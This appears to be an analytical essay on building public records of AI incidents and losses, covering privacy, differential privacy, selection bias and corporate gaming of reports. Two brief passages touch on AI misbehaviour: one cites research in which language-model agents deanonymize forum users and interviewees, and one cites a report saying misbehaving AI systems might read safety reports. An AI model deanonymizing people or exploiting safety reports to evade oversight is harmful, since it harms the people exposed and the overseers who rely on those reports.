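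The alliance therefore proposed ending all reporting on driver assistance, which would leave NHTSA to rely on complaints and its other reporting rules. For the remaining reports, it proposed shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, as in an international regulation that the EU uses. NHTSA rejected both proposals. It said that driver-assistance reports had informed numerous investigations, and that 30 seconds allowed for confusion when control passes between the system and the driver. A shorter window would also have made it harder to compare new reports with old ones.

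Consumer and safety groups want NHTSA to collect and publish more crash data. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that carmakers have to report only the crashes they know about, so a carmaker that collects less crash data has less to report. Consumer Reports wants any company that can receive data from its vehicles to be required to look for crashes. Ford's case supports this argument, because the company already received data on how drivers used BlueCruise. Consumer Reports also thinks companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

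In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for a ban on redacting whole descriptions and questioned why companies may hide road names that other federal crash databases include. NHTSA answered that federal law limits what it can release, but said it would keep reviewing companies' claims of confidentiality.

IIHS also wants every company to report its monthly mileage by location. Its researchers want driverless miles separated from supervised ones, and they want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash so that people can calculate a rate without reading hundreds of descriptions. Mileage should be easy for robotaxi operators to report, since they track their own fleets and Waymo already publishes its figures. It would be harder for companies that sell cars to the public, because they would need to know how far customers drove with the system switched on. NHTSA could therefore start with driverless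 fleets, where mileage would be most useful because their crash reports are the most complete.

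## Can records be published without exposing people, trade secrets or security weaknesses?

A government can publish records of most ordinary losses without much danger. Outsiders most need to see records of the largest losses, but these are harder to publish safely because each loss is nearly unique. A crash description may contain a victim's details, a trade secret and a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Each of these calls for a different remedy, but carmakers can ask to withhold the whole description as confidential.

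Users and victims may need privacy for life, but nobody needs their names to estimate risk, so a regulator can remove the names permanently. Trade secrets, such as the number of payments an agent makes, usually lose their value with age. A security weakness is most dangerous before someone fixes it. Delaying publication therefore works well for trade secrets and security weaknesses but does little to protect privacy.

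### Matching records to people

Removing names doesn't hide whom a record describes if someone can match the other details to a public source. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney learned that Massachusetts planned to share medical records of state employees that still included birth date, gender and ZIP code. Sweeney, in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, recalls the calculation that worried her:

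365 birthdays × 2 genders × 78 years of age = 56,940 combinations

An average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people, so many of them must have a combination of birth date and gender that nobody else there shares. Sweeney bought the list of 54,805 voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. William Weld, the governor, was the only voter on it with his birth date, gender and ZIP code, and only one medical record matched all three.

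Her later test is closer to what could happen with AI incidents, because it matched news stories to records. She paid $50 for Washington State's file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011. The file contained no names, but local newspapers often gave the name, age and home town of someone hurt in a crash or an assault. From these details, she found exactly one matching hospital record in 35 of 81 cases (43 per cent), and an independent party confirmed every match. Someone could similarly match a news story about an AI failure to a public incident table.

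Experts disagree about how often re-identification does real harm. Sweeney cites a review that found only 14 published re-identification attacks and dismissed 11 of them as demonstrations by researchers. She found no reported privacy violations from state hospital files, but a person who loses a job over a leaked diagnosis would rarely be able to trace the leak. The reporter who identified a surgeon in the federal malpractice file showed that people outside universities also re-identify records.

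### Why transcripts are harder to clean than forms

Identifying people from free text used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could do it. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who had.

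A harder test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists, as far as Lermen and colleagues could verify by hand. They report that an earlier study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), identified six of 24.

A regulator can decide how precisely to publish each field of a claim form, but an agent's log has no fixed set of fields. The distributor's log would contain suppliers' names, bank details and the wording of invoices, and a reader might recognize the firm from one unusual product even after all the names were removed. Much of the log would also concern suppliers who never agreed to share anything with an AI company.

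Software that removes identifying details from text also misses some. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) told a small Claude model to summarize invented medical chats and leave out identifying information. The summaries still revealed the patient's gender in 53 per cent of the chats and the age in 22 per cent.

One solution is to publish no free text. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, recommends categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. This is safer, but it can remove information analysts need. The insurance institute's researchers had to read crash descriptions to decide which crashes were serious enough to count. A regulator could have its own staff read the descriptions and publish their judgments as codes.

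### Hiding a record among similar ones

The simplest formal rule is *k-anonymity*, under which every published combination of identifying details must fit at least *k* records. A regulator replaces exact values with ranges until the groups are large enough, then withholds any record that still stands out. In this invented example, *k* is three and all four firms used the same model:

| Deployer | Published as | Loss |
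|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 84 employees | Midwest, 50–99 employees | $200,000 |
| Michigan, 61 employees | Midwest, 50–99 employees | $90,000 |
| Illinois, 97 employees | Midwest, 50–99 employees | $310,000 |
| Texas, 4,200 employees | Withheld | $60 million |

The regulator has published three of the four records, but the one it withheld accounts for 99 per cent of the money lost. A big deployer is more likely to be both unusual and the source of a very large loss, so a rule that withholds records from unusual deployers tends to remove the largest losses from the published data.

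It also protects less than it seems to. Anyone who knows that the Ohio firm is in the file learns which model it used, because all three firms in its group used the same one. Readers can sometimes recover a withheld figure by subtraction, too. If the regulator also published the total loss of $60.6 million, anyone could work out that the missing record was a $60 million loss.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has drafted a stricter standard. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three tests: whether a reader can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person. A publisher can apply these tests separately to each party that will hold the data, since a model provider with its own logs could recognize records that a stranger could not. The guidelines were open for comment until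 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They cover information about people, so a regulator would need a separate rule for company secrets.

A publisher can go further than ranges and release *synthetic data*, which are artificial rows drawn from a statistical model fitted to the real records. These are useful for learning the format and testing code, but they are poor evidence about catastrophes. If the publisher assumed that losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, an outsider who analyzed the artificial losses would get back an index of about 1. A more flexible model might copy the few largest real losses so closely that it exposed them.

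### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever else they know. The publisher adds random noise, so that the results would look much the same with or without that record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of results E, a method M must satisfy

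Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often zero. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the distributor's claim is in the data. If δ is zero, the published results can raise that estimate to at most 73 per cent when ε is 1 and at most 51 per cent when ε is 0.04.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is

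sensitivity ÷ ε

where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change the result. One claim changes a count of claims by one, so at ε = 1 a regulator could publish a count of 400 with a typical error of about one. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for some results of the 2020 census, as *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) notes.

### The conflict with tail estimation

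A total in dollars is much harder to protect than a count. If one claim could be as large as $1 billion, the noise at ε = 1 must average

$1 billion ÷ 1 = $1 billion

even in a year without such a claim. The usual solution is to cap each claim before adding them up. The table uses the earlier example of 20 losses a year above $1 million with a tail index of 1.

| Cap on each claim | Average total after the cap | Average noise at ε = 1 | Noise as a share of the total |
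|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20 million | $1 million | 5 per cent |
| $10 million | $66 million | $10 million | 15 per cent |
| $100 million | $112 million | $100 million | 89 per cent |
| $1 billion | $158 million | $1 billion | 630 per cent |

With the lowest cap, every claim counts as $1 million, so the total shows only the number of claims. The noise is six times the total with the highest cap.

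*Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in business statistics, where one hospital may employ most of a county's workers. Seeman and colleagues report that, in their simulation of 1,000 heavy-tailed records, the noise exceeded the expected total by orders of magnitude at every setting. That seems overstated, because their measure divides a squared error by an unsquared total. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and the best possible cap, the typical error would be about 8 per cent of the total for a tail index of 1.5 and 27 per cent for 1.2. AI claims would be a harder case, because there are fewer of them and their tail may be heavier.

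The best cap is hard to find because it depends on the confidential data. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) says there are few tools for choosing a cap privately. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) finds that the Laplace method seems to need a very high cap to avoid large bias on skewed data.

The tail index is easier to protect than the total because analysts estimate it from logarithms. A $1 billion claim is 1,000 times the $1 million threshold, but it adds only ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to the sum of logarithms. For 100 claims that sum is about 100, so noise with an average size of 6.9 would be tolerable, raising the standard error of the index from 0.10 to about 0.14. The earlier estimate for a $10 billion loss, once in 79 to 3,155 years, would widen to about once in 40 to 6,300 years.

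However, outsiders who saw only a noisy index would have to trust that the largest losses follow the same pattern as the rest. They couldn't check this from noisy counts of claims by size either. In the example, only one claim in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion, so the true count above $1 billion would nearly always be zero or one, and noise of about one claim would hide the difference. That noise could therefore hide the first sign of a separate cause of very large losses.

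Seeman and colleagues suggest giving large records weaker protection. Their method splits each record into pieces below a set size, and the privacy loss grows with the square of the number of pieces. A business with 150 workers, split into three pieces of 50, has nine times the privacy loss of an unsplit record. A $1 billion claim split into $1 million pieces would have a million times the loss of an unsplit record, which is effectively no protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* proposes methods in which the privacy loss grows much more slowly, and points out that large firms often have to disclose such figures anyway.

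A regulator could publish the largest AI losses individually, after removing details about victims, and add noise only to smaller claims, which are numerous enough for estimates to remain useful. Hiding the size of a large loss that is already in the news protects almost nobody and makes estimates of extreme losses unreliable. Anyone who reads the news would recognize Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in a claims table, even with the company's name removed. Some large losses never reach the news, and for those lawmakers would have to decide whether the public interest outweighs the firm's wish for secrecy.

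### Systems that publish grouped AI use

Google already publishes some AI usage statistics with differential privacy. Its Urania system sorts conversations into groups, adds noise to each group's size and drops small groups. A language model then picks keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes a description of each group from its most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

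Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people generated or edited images with Google's Gemini assistant. They kept ε at or below 0.04 for all the published figures together, which gives each conversation very strong protection. The protection is weaker for people with many conversations in the data. One conversation can change the probability of any given result by at most about 4 per cent, but 100 conversations from the same person can change it by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55.

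The published data also left out groups with fewer than 50 conversations, so a failure that occurred in fewer than one in 42,000 conversations would never have its own group. The data could show common uses, such as designing logos, but not that a model had given 30 people the same dangerous advice.

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, protects privacy by using language models to remove identifying details and by setting minimum group sizes. Liu and colleagues compare this to a loose form of *k*-anonymity without a formal guarantee. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies for outside teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only group descriptions and counts.

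Research teams could therefore pursue questions that Anthropic had not chosen, but they could not check the answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The teams tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked on those chats gave misleading results for Claude's users. Anthropic removed the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected the question was badly worded.

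Such errors could badly distort an estimate of how often AI fails. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The pilot also left out business-plan customers and API users, so it would have missed the distributor's payment agent.

Two tests of the system's privacy had different results. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the pilot's results. The researchers could not identify any user, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of the system, filled it with public chats and made-up medical ones, and let an attacker add conversations. When the copy ran on Claude models and held 1,000 chats, an attacker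 who already knew five of a patient's symptoms could extract the disease in 26 per cent of cases. With 100,000 chats the figure fell to 2 per cent, but every disease the attacker extracted was correct.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because the company samples at random from a very large number of conversations and doesn't reveal the dates until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn enough about a study to target it. The real success rate would probably be well below 2 per cent at Anthropic's scale. But the Imperial test isn't conclusive, because its attackers worked only from published results. Peter Kairouz, one of the critics, helped develop Urania, a rival system at Google, so he is not a neutral judge.

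### Secrets that expire

The distributor might not want competitors to know that its agent made 20,000 payments in April. A regulator could publish a range under an anonymous code and release the exact figure a year later, when it would reveal little about current business. Without such protection, firms that fear exposure may report less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU aviation law, which requires both reporting and the removal of identifying details.

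Details that expose a security weakness should stay out of the public record until the provider has fixed it. The distributor's loss occurred because the model, after an update, misread one style of invoice. A criminal who knew the style could send such invoices on purpose, so until then the record should include only the fact that the model misread a document. An analyst estimating catastrophic risk doesn't need to know the invoice style, but other firms that run the same model do, so the provider would have to warn them privately.

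Some methods of attack may work for years, and a regulator may never be able to publish them. In its pilot, Anthropic published most of what it found about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. All its redactions together affected less than 5 per cent of groups and conversations in each study, so withholding such details need not remove much of the data.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish summaries, redacted where necessary to protect intellectual property or public safety, and send regulators a confidential annex on insider threats. Another reason it gives for redaction is that misbehaving AI systems might read the reports. It also argues that confidentiality alone does not justify withholding important safety information from a regulator with the authority to see it.

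### Who can check an estimate

A *secure research centre* is another way to share sensitive records. Approved researchers analyze the real data on computers from which they can't copy anything, and staff check each table or chart before it leaves. The main forms of access compare as follows:

| Access | What outsiders receive | Who can check an estimate of very large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Public rows | Each incident, with some details removed or in ranges | Anyone, if the largest losses are included |
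| Public totals with noise | Counts and capped sums | Nobody outside, because the largest losses are hidden |
| Queries run by the data holder | Answers to approved questions | Outsiders can repeat the analysis but can't check the answers |
| Secure research centre | Exact records on site | Any approved researcher |
| Regulator only | The regulator's conclusions | The regulator's staff |

Giving approved researchers access to records can produce useful work, as it did for the flood-damage study that used confidential insurance claims. But others can check the findings only if the centre granting access also admits people who expect to disagree with the first result, such as a rival insurer's analysts. If a model provider chose the researchers itself, it could keep its critics out.

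These forms of access can be combined. After Sweeney's test, Washington State let anyone download summary tables, sold a redacted file to anyone who signed an agreement, and kept the full file for applicants who passed a review. An AI regulator could do the same, with the largest events in the public file and agents' logs in the restricted one. It could also publish a synthetic copy of the restricted file. An outsider could write and test code on the copy, then ask the centre to run it on the real records. A critic could then change one assumption and ask the centre to rerun it.

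If only regulators can see the records, a mistake in the official estimate could last for decades, because outsiders would lack the evidence to make a rival estimate. Insurers once made such a rival estimate for reactor accidents.

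## How do selective reporting and gaming distort the data?

A regulator can publish only the losses that someone reports to it. Most losses never appear in the published data, and large losses may be missing more or less often than small ones. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when recorded events differ systematically from unrecorded ones. It can change an estimate of the risk of a $10 billion loss more than tenfold, even if every published record is accurate. Firms can add to the error by *gaming*, which means changing what they report, or how they classify it, to look better without becoming safer.

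### Where losses drop out

In an invented example, 1,000 firms each lose $1 million to an AI failure, and a regulator collects its data from insurers. The table gives invented figures for the share of losses that passes each step between the firms and the regulator, for losses of $1 million and of $1 billion.

| Step | $1 million loss | $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 80 per cent | 100 per cent |
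| The firm realises that AI caused it | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |
| The firm has insurance that covers it | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| The firm makes a claim | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| The insurer reports it as an AI loss | 50 per cent | 60 per cent |
| All five steps | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |

Firms notice 800 of the 1,000 smaller losses and trace 400 of those to AI. Of these 400 losses, 200 are insured. Firms file claims for 100 of the insured losses, and insurers report 50 of those claims as AI losses.

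Firms can miss an AI agent's failure because the agent can go on producing plausible but wrong output. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. A firm that does notice a failure may blame something else. The distributor's clerk, for example, might have assumed that a supplier had sent the wrong bank details. Some firms have no insurance or a policy that excludes AI, and others don't claim because the loss barely exceeds the deductible or they fear a higher premium. Even after a claim, the insurer may classify it as a crime loss, refuse to share its data, or be bound by a confidential settlement.

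Asking victims directly would recover some of these losses, but few people report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 per cent of consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority.

### Why insured firms may differ from others

Insurers' records would be misleading even if every insured firm reported every loss, because insured firms are not a random sample. Suppose 500 careful firms lose an average of $2,000 a year each to AI failures and 500 careless firms lose an average of $10,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $6,000. The careful firms find this too expensive and go without, so the insurer's records show an average loss of $10,000 per firm, while the average for all 1,000 firms is $6,000. Insurers call this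 *adverse selection*.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is high for AI agents because customers know far more about their own systems than insurers do. Firms with similar systems can also differ greatly in how well they control them. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several leading models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers had used different safeguards.

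Insurers' own choices can bias the data in the opposite direction. An insurer that inspects its customers and turns away the worst will have records that make AI look safer than it is. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, whereas in another, only one business in five had mature governance. Trout and colleagues accept that underwriters may have picked the better-run firms, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. The two surveys also used different questions. Nobody yet knows whether insured firms are better or worse than average, and finding out would also require deployment data from uninsured firms.

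### What selection does to the tail

If the chance of being recorded depends on the size of a loss, the record will give the wrong tail index. Suppose that AI causes 20 losses a year above $1 million, with a true tail index of 1.2, and that the chance of a loss entering the record is

0.05 × (loss ÷ $1 million)^0.3

This gives 5 per cent at $1 million and 40 per cent at $1 billion, as in the earlier table, and 79 per cent at $10 billion. The chance reaches 100 per cent at about $22 billion and stays there for larger losses. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2, the number of losses close to size x is proportional to x^(−1.2 − 1). Multiplying by the chance of being recorded gives

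x^(−2.2) × x^0.3 = x^(−1.9) = x^(−0.9 − 1)

The recorded losses up to $22 billion therefore also follow a Pareto pattern, but with an index of 0.9. They form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as complete data would, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The record contains only about 1.3 losses a year above $1 million. Suppose the analyst learns from a survey that there are really 20, and scales the record up accordingly but keeps the index of 0.9. The yearly rate of losses above $10 billion then compares with the true rate as follows:

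True rate: 20 × 10,000^(−1.2) ≈ 0.0003

Estimate: 20 × 10,000^(−0.9) ≈ 0.005

The estimate is about 16 times too high.

| Loss of at least | True frequency | Record as it stands | Estimate from 20 losses and an index of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 a year | 1.3 a year | 20 a year |
| $100 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 47 years | Once in 3 years |
| $1 billion | Once in 199 years | Once in 382 years | Once in 25 years |
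| $10 billion | Once in 3,155 years | Once in 3,410 years | Once in 199 years |

The analyst's estimate for the largest losses would have been more accurate without the correction. Most losses of that size get recorded, so the uncorrected record is nearly right about them, though it badly undercounts small ones. Scaling every count up by the same factor fixes that undercount but makes the count of large losses too high. The proper correction weights each recorded loss by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, so a $1 million loss counts as 20 losses and a $1 billion loss as 2.5. This requires an estimate of how that chance varies with size, which can't be made from the record alone.

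Secret settlements cause the opposite error, because a company facing a large and embarrassing claim has more reason to pay for silence. Hospitals have similarly used the corporate shield to keep doctors' names out of the malpractice data bank. Suppose that every $1 million loss is recorded, but the chance of recording a larger loss falls in proportion to its size to the power 0.3, so that only 6 per cent of $10 billion losses are recorded. This raises the recorded index to 1.5. An analyst who uses that index with the correct figure of 20 losses a year will expect a $10 billion loss once in 50,000 years, one-sixteenth of the true rate.

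If the chance of being recorded varies with size to the power b, then

recorded index = true index − b

An index of 0.9 in the record could therefore come from a true index of 1.2 with b at 0.3, or from a true index of 0.6 with b at −0.3. With 20 losses a year above $1 million, a $10 billion loss would happen once in 3,155 years in the first case and once in 13 years in the second. More records of the same kind wouldn't help decide between the two cases.

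Secrecy probably matters most for losses in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A listed company would struggle to hide a loss of several billion dollars from its investors, but a large firm can include a $50 million settlement in its accounts without listing it separately. If so, b varies with the size of the loss, and no single adjustment will correct the whole tail.

### Estimating what is missing from two lists

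*Capture-recapture* is a way to estimate how many incidents nobody has recorded. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose that one list contains 400 AI incidents, another contains 300, and 60 incidents appear on both. The first list includes 60 of the 300 incidents on the second, or 20 per cent. If it also includes 20 per cent of all incidents, the total is

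400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

The two lists together contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 of an estimated 2,000 are missing from both. Because the overlap between the lists varies by chance, the 95 per cent range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Existing AI lists probably violate this assumption. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found only one database besides the AI Incident Database that tried to collect all public reports of AI harm, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository. Both relied on media reports submitted by members of the public.

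If both lists draw only on the news, the 2,000 is an estimate of how many incidents reached the news. If the press covered one incident in ten, the true total would be 20,000, but the overlap between the lists would be the same.

Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. The two databases classify harm differently, and one includes controversies as well as incidents. If an analyst failed to recognize 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 3,000.

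A list of insurance claims would be better to compare with a news-based list, although claims that firms pay quietly to avoid publicity would appear only on the insurance list. That would reduce the overlap and make the estimated total too high. With a third source, an analyst could test whether any two lists overlap more or less than they would if they were independent. Comparing lists can also help to correct the tail of the loss distribution. If 6 per cent of insurers' small losses but 40 per cent of their large ones appeared in the news, an analyst could roughly measure how the chance of being reported rises with the size of the loss. There would be too few of the very largest losses to make this comparison.

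### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

The records discussed so far were missing mostly because of ignorance or discretion. Heart surgery offers evidence of how people respond when a government publishes scores that can damage them. New York began publishing death rates for each hospital's bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see warning signs that no adjustment includes, so turning away risky patients could still improve a score.

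Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. Their comparison group was everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals admit these patients however ill they are, so surgeons could not select them. They measured illness by the hospital care patients had needed in the previous year. After the report cards appeared, illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by 3.74 to 5.30 per cent relative to the rest of the country, depending on the measure and the assumed starting date. Illness among heart attack patients did not fall.

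A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1 per cent, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, who had been in hospital, the rate of returning with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4 per cent, and the rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5 per cent. Their death rate rose clearly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

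An analyst who looked only at bypass patients would have reached the opposite conclusion, because their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar fall and credited better surgery, while Dranove and colleagues attribute it to healthier patients. The published figures left out patients who did not get an operation, so the score could improve while heart patients as a whole did worse.

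The evidence that surgeons became choosier is strong. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, although other surveys found little effect on decisions. It is less certain that the report cards did more harm than good. They also steered more of the sickest patients to teaching hospitals, and the study covers at most the first four years, so it could have missed slower improvements in care. Only two states had these report cards, so it is harder to rule out other local causes.

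Later work has not settled the matter. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites a study by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that report cards both raise quality and change which patients surgeons choose, but only when the report cards are public. It adds that patients also choose their surgeons, so a change in a surgeon's patients may not be the surgeon's doing.

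### Device reports outside the public database

Regulators can also allow companies to keep individual reports out of public data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. From 1997 it let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and these summaries did not go into MAUDE. In a June 2019 statement, Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the agency had granted 108 such exemptions so that its staff could concentrate on new dangers (Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*).

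Doctors and researchers who searched MAUDE could not see how much was missing. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed the practice in March 2019. The FDA ended it that June and released the old reports, which described 5.7 million incidents. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* reports that MAUDE had contained 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the summaries. The FDA later regulated staplers more strictly.

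The summaries were supposed to exclude deaths, apart from some involving older heart valves. Reporters found 176 deaths in them, including 59 that did not qualify for the exception, and only eight of the 59 appeared to have been corrected. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 per cent of all reports. That is true but not very reassuring, because the rarest and worst outcomes matter most for estimating tail risk.

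From 2017 the FDA required manufacturers to put a companion report in MAUDE giving the number of events in each summary, but the details of those events still went elsewhere. RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting* cites FDA figures showing that manufacturers reported more than 190,000 injuries and 45,000 malfunctions in summaries in the first nine months of 2018. Under a newer voluntary program, manufacturers can still summarize malfunctions for 87 per cent of device types, but not deaths or serious injuries.

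Counting rows in MAUDE can undercount or overcount events. One row may summarize many events. An event reported separately by a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient takes up four rows, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. The old summaries are now public, but they are still in separate files.

### How firms could game AI records

No comparable study of AI companies exists, but these cases suggest several ways firms could distort an AI record without lying outright.

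The simplest way to game the data is to relabel an incident. A bank could call a misdirected payment a clerical error because an employee had approved it, or a provider could call a harmful answer misuse because the user had phrased the question oddly. Vague rules make this easier. Wei and Heim give the example of US rules that did not clearly define which defect documents carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

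Firms can also stay under a reporting threshold. If the law requires reports of losses above $1 million, a firm could record one $1.2 million loss as two of $600,000, or choose a valuation of $990,000. Event codes would expose the split. An analyst could look for low valuations by comparing the number of losses just below the threshold with the number just above it. In the earlier example, ten years should produce about 27 losses between $900,000 and $1 million and 22 between $1 million and $1.1 million. Counts of 40 and 9 would be suspicious, but only a regulator that collected data on some losses below the threshold would see them.

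Exemptions, like thresholds, can leave incidents unreported. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. According to a 2023 study by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, companies failed to report such thefts even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

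A third method leaves the incidents alone and inflates the exposure. The distributor's agent made 40 errors in 20,000 payments, or two per thousand. If the firm also had it check account balances 180,000 times and counted each check as a task, the rate would be

40 ÷ 200,000 = 0.2 per thousand

and the agent would seem ten times as reliable. The same thing can happen without any intention to deceive. Trout and colleagues think that the falling ratio of AI incidents to use partly reflects people learning which tasks AI does well. That is sensible behaviour, but it means that a lower ratio need not make AI any safer for difficult tasks. Publishing separate rates by type of task and by the money at stake would remove much of the distortion.

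Weakening detection may be the hardest form of gaming to prove. If the distributor told its clerk to stop checking payments, the ten near misses would become losses, some of which might never be discovered. The firm would report fewer problems while losing more money. Carmakers that collect little data from their vehicles already know of fewer crashes to report, whatever their motives.

Firms could also avoid difficult cases, as the surgeons did. A provider of medical AI might refuse hospitals with the sickest patients, or serve them through a product outside the reporting rules. One remedy, based on Dranove and colleagues' method, is to measure outcomes in a group that the reporting firm can't select. For payment agents, that could mean counting all misdirected payments at a bank, whether or not AI was involved. If AI errors fell but total errors did not, someone probably relabelled the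 errors or moved the risky work elsewhere.

### Audits and independent sources

An auditor can compare a firm's reports with its payment records, system logs and insurance claims. If the regulator picks firms at random, the audits also measure how much is missing from the public record. For example, if auditors find 200 losses and the firms had reported 20 of them, the reporting rate is about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 15 per cent.

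Nearly all those losses would be small. In the earlier example, only about one in 4,000 losses above $1 million exceeds $1 billion, so random audits could not establish how completely firms report the largest ones. A regulator would have to look for those individually, in company accounts, court files and insurers' reserves. Auditors will also miss failures that were never logged, so firms should have to keep basic logs whether or not anything goes wrong.

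Shuren wanted the FDA to depend less on reports. He warned that they can be incomplete, late, duplicated or biased, and favored *active surveillance*, in which software searches routine medical data for signs of problems. Active surveillance depends on a code that identifies each device wherever patients use it. An AI regulator could do something similar with model version codes and records that deployers create for other purposes, such as refunds and reversed payments. The method suits common failures with a recognizable pattern, but it would be much less likely to find a kind of failure nobody had thought to search for.

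Several sources are better than one if they fail in different ways. Dixon and Frase propose combining compulsory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from professionals, and reports from the public and journalists. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Wide coverage is possible in aviation, where the FAA's overlapping sources capture an estimated 91 per cent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. But bird strikes are easy to recognize and nobody is blamed for them, and few AI failures share both traits.

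### Penalties and protection

Compulsory reporting does bring in reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database. They also cite Kesari's finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. This result is persuasive because consumers made the complaints, so companies could not have lowered the number by reporting less. It shows that the duty reduced harm, but not how complete the companies' breach reports were.

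A penalty deters concealment only if the regulator has a reasonable chance of discovering it. The maximum fine for a series of unreported automated-vehicle crashes is about $139 million. If a regulator discovered one hidden series in 20, the expected fine would be at most

0.05 × $139 million ≈ $7 million

A company that expected disclosing an incident to cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers would save money by hiding it. Audits and penalties therefore work much better together than separately. Fines should apply to hiding an incident or failing to look for it, because a fine for having one gives firms another reason to stop looking.

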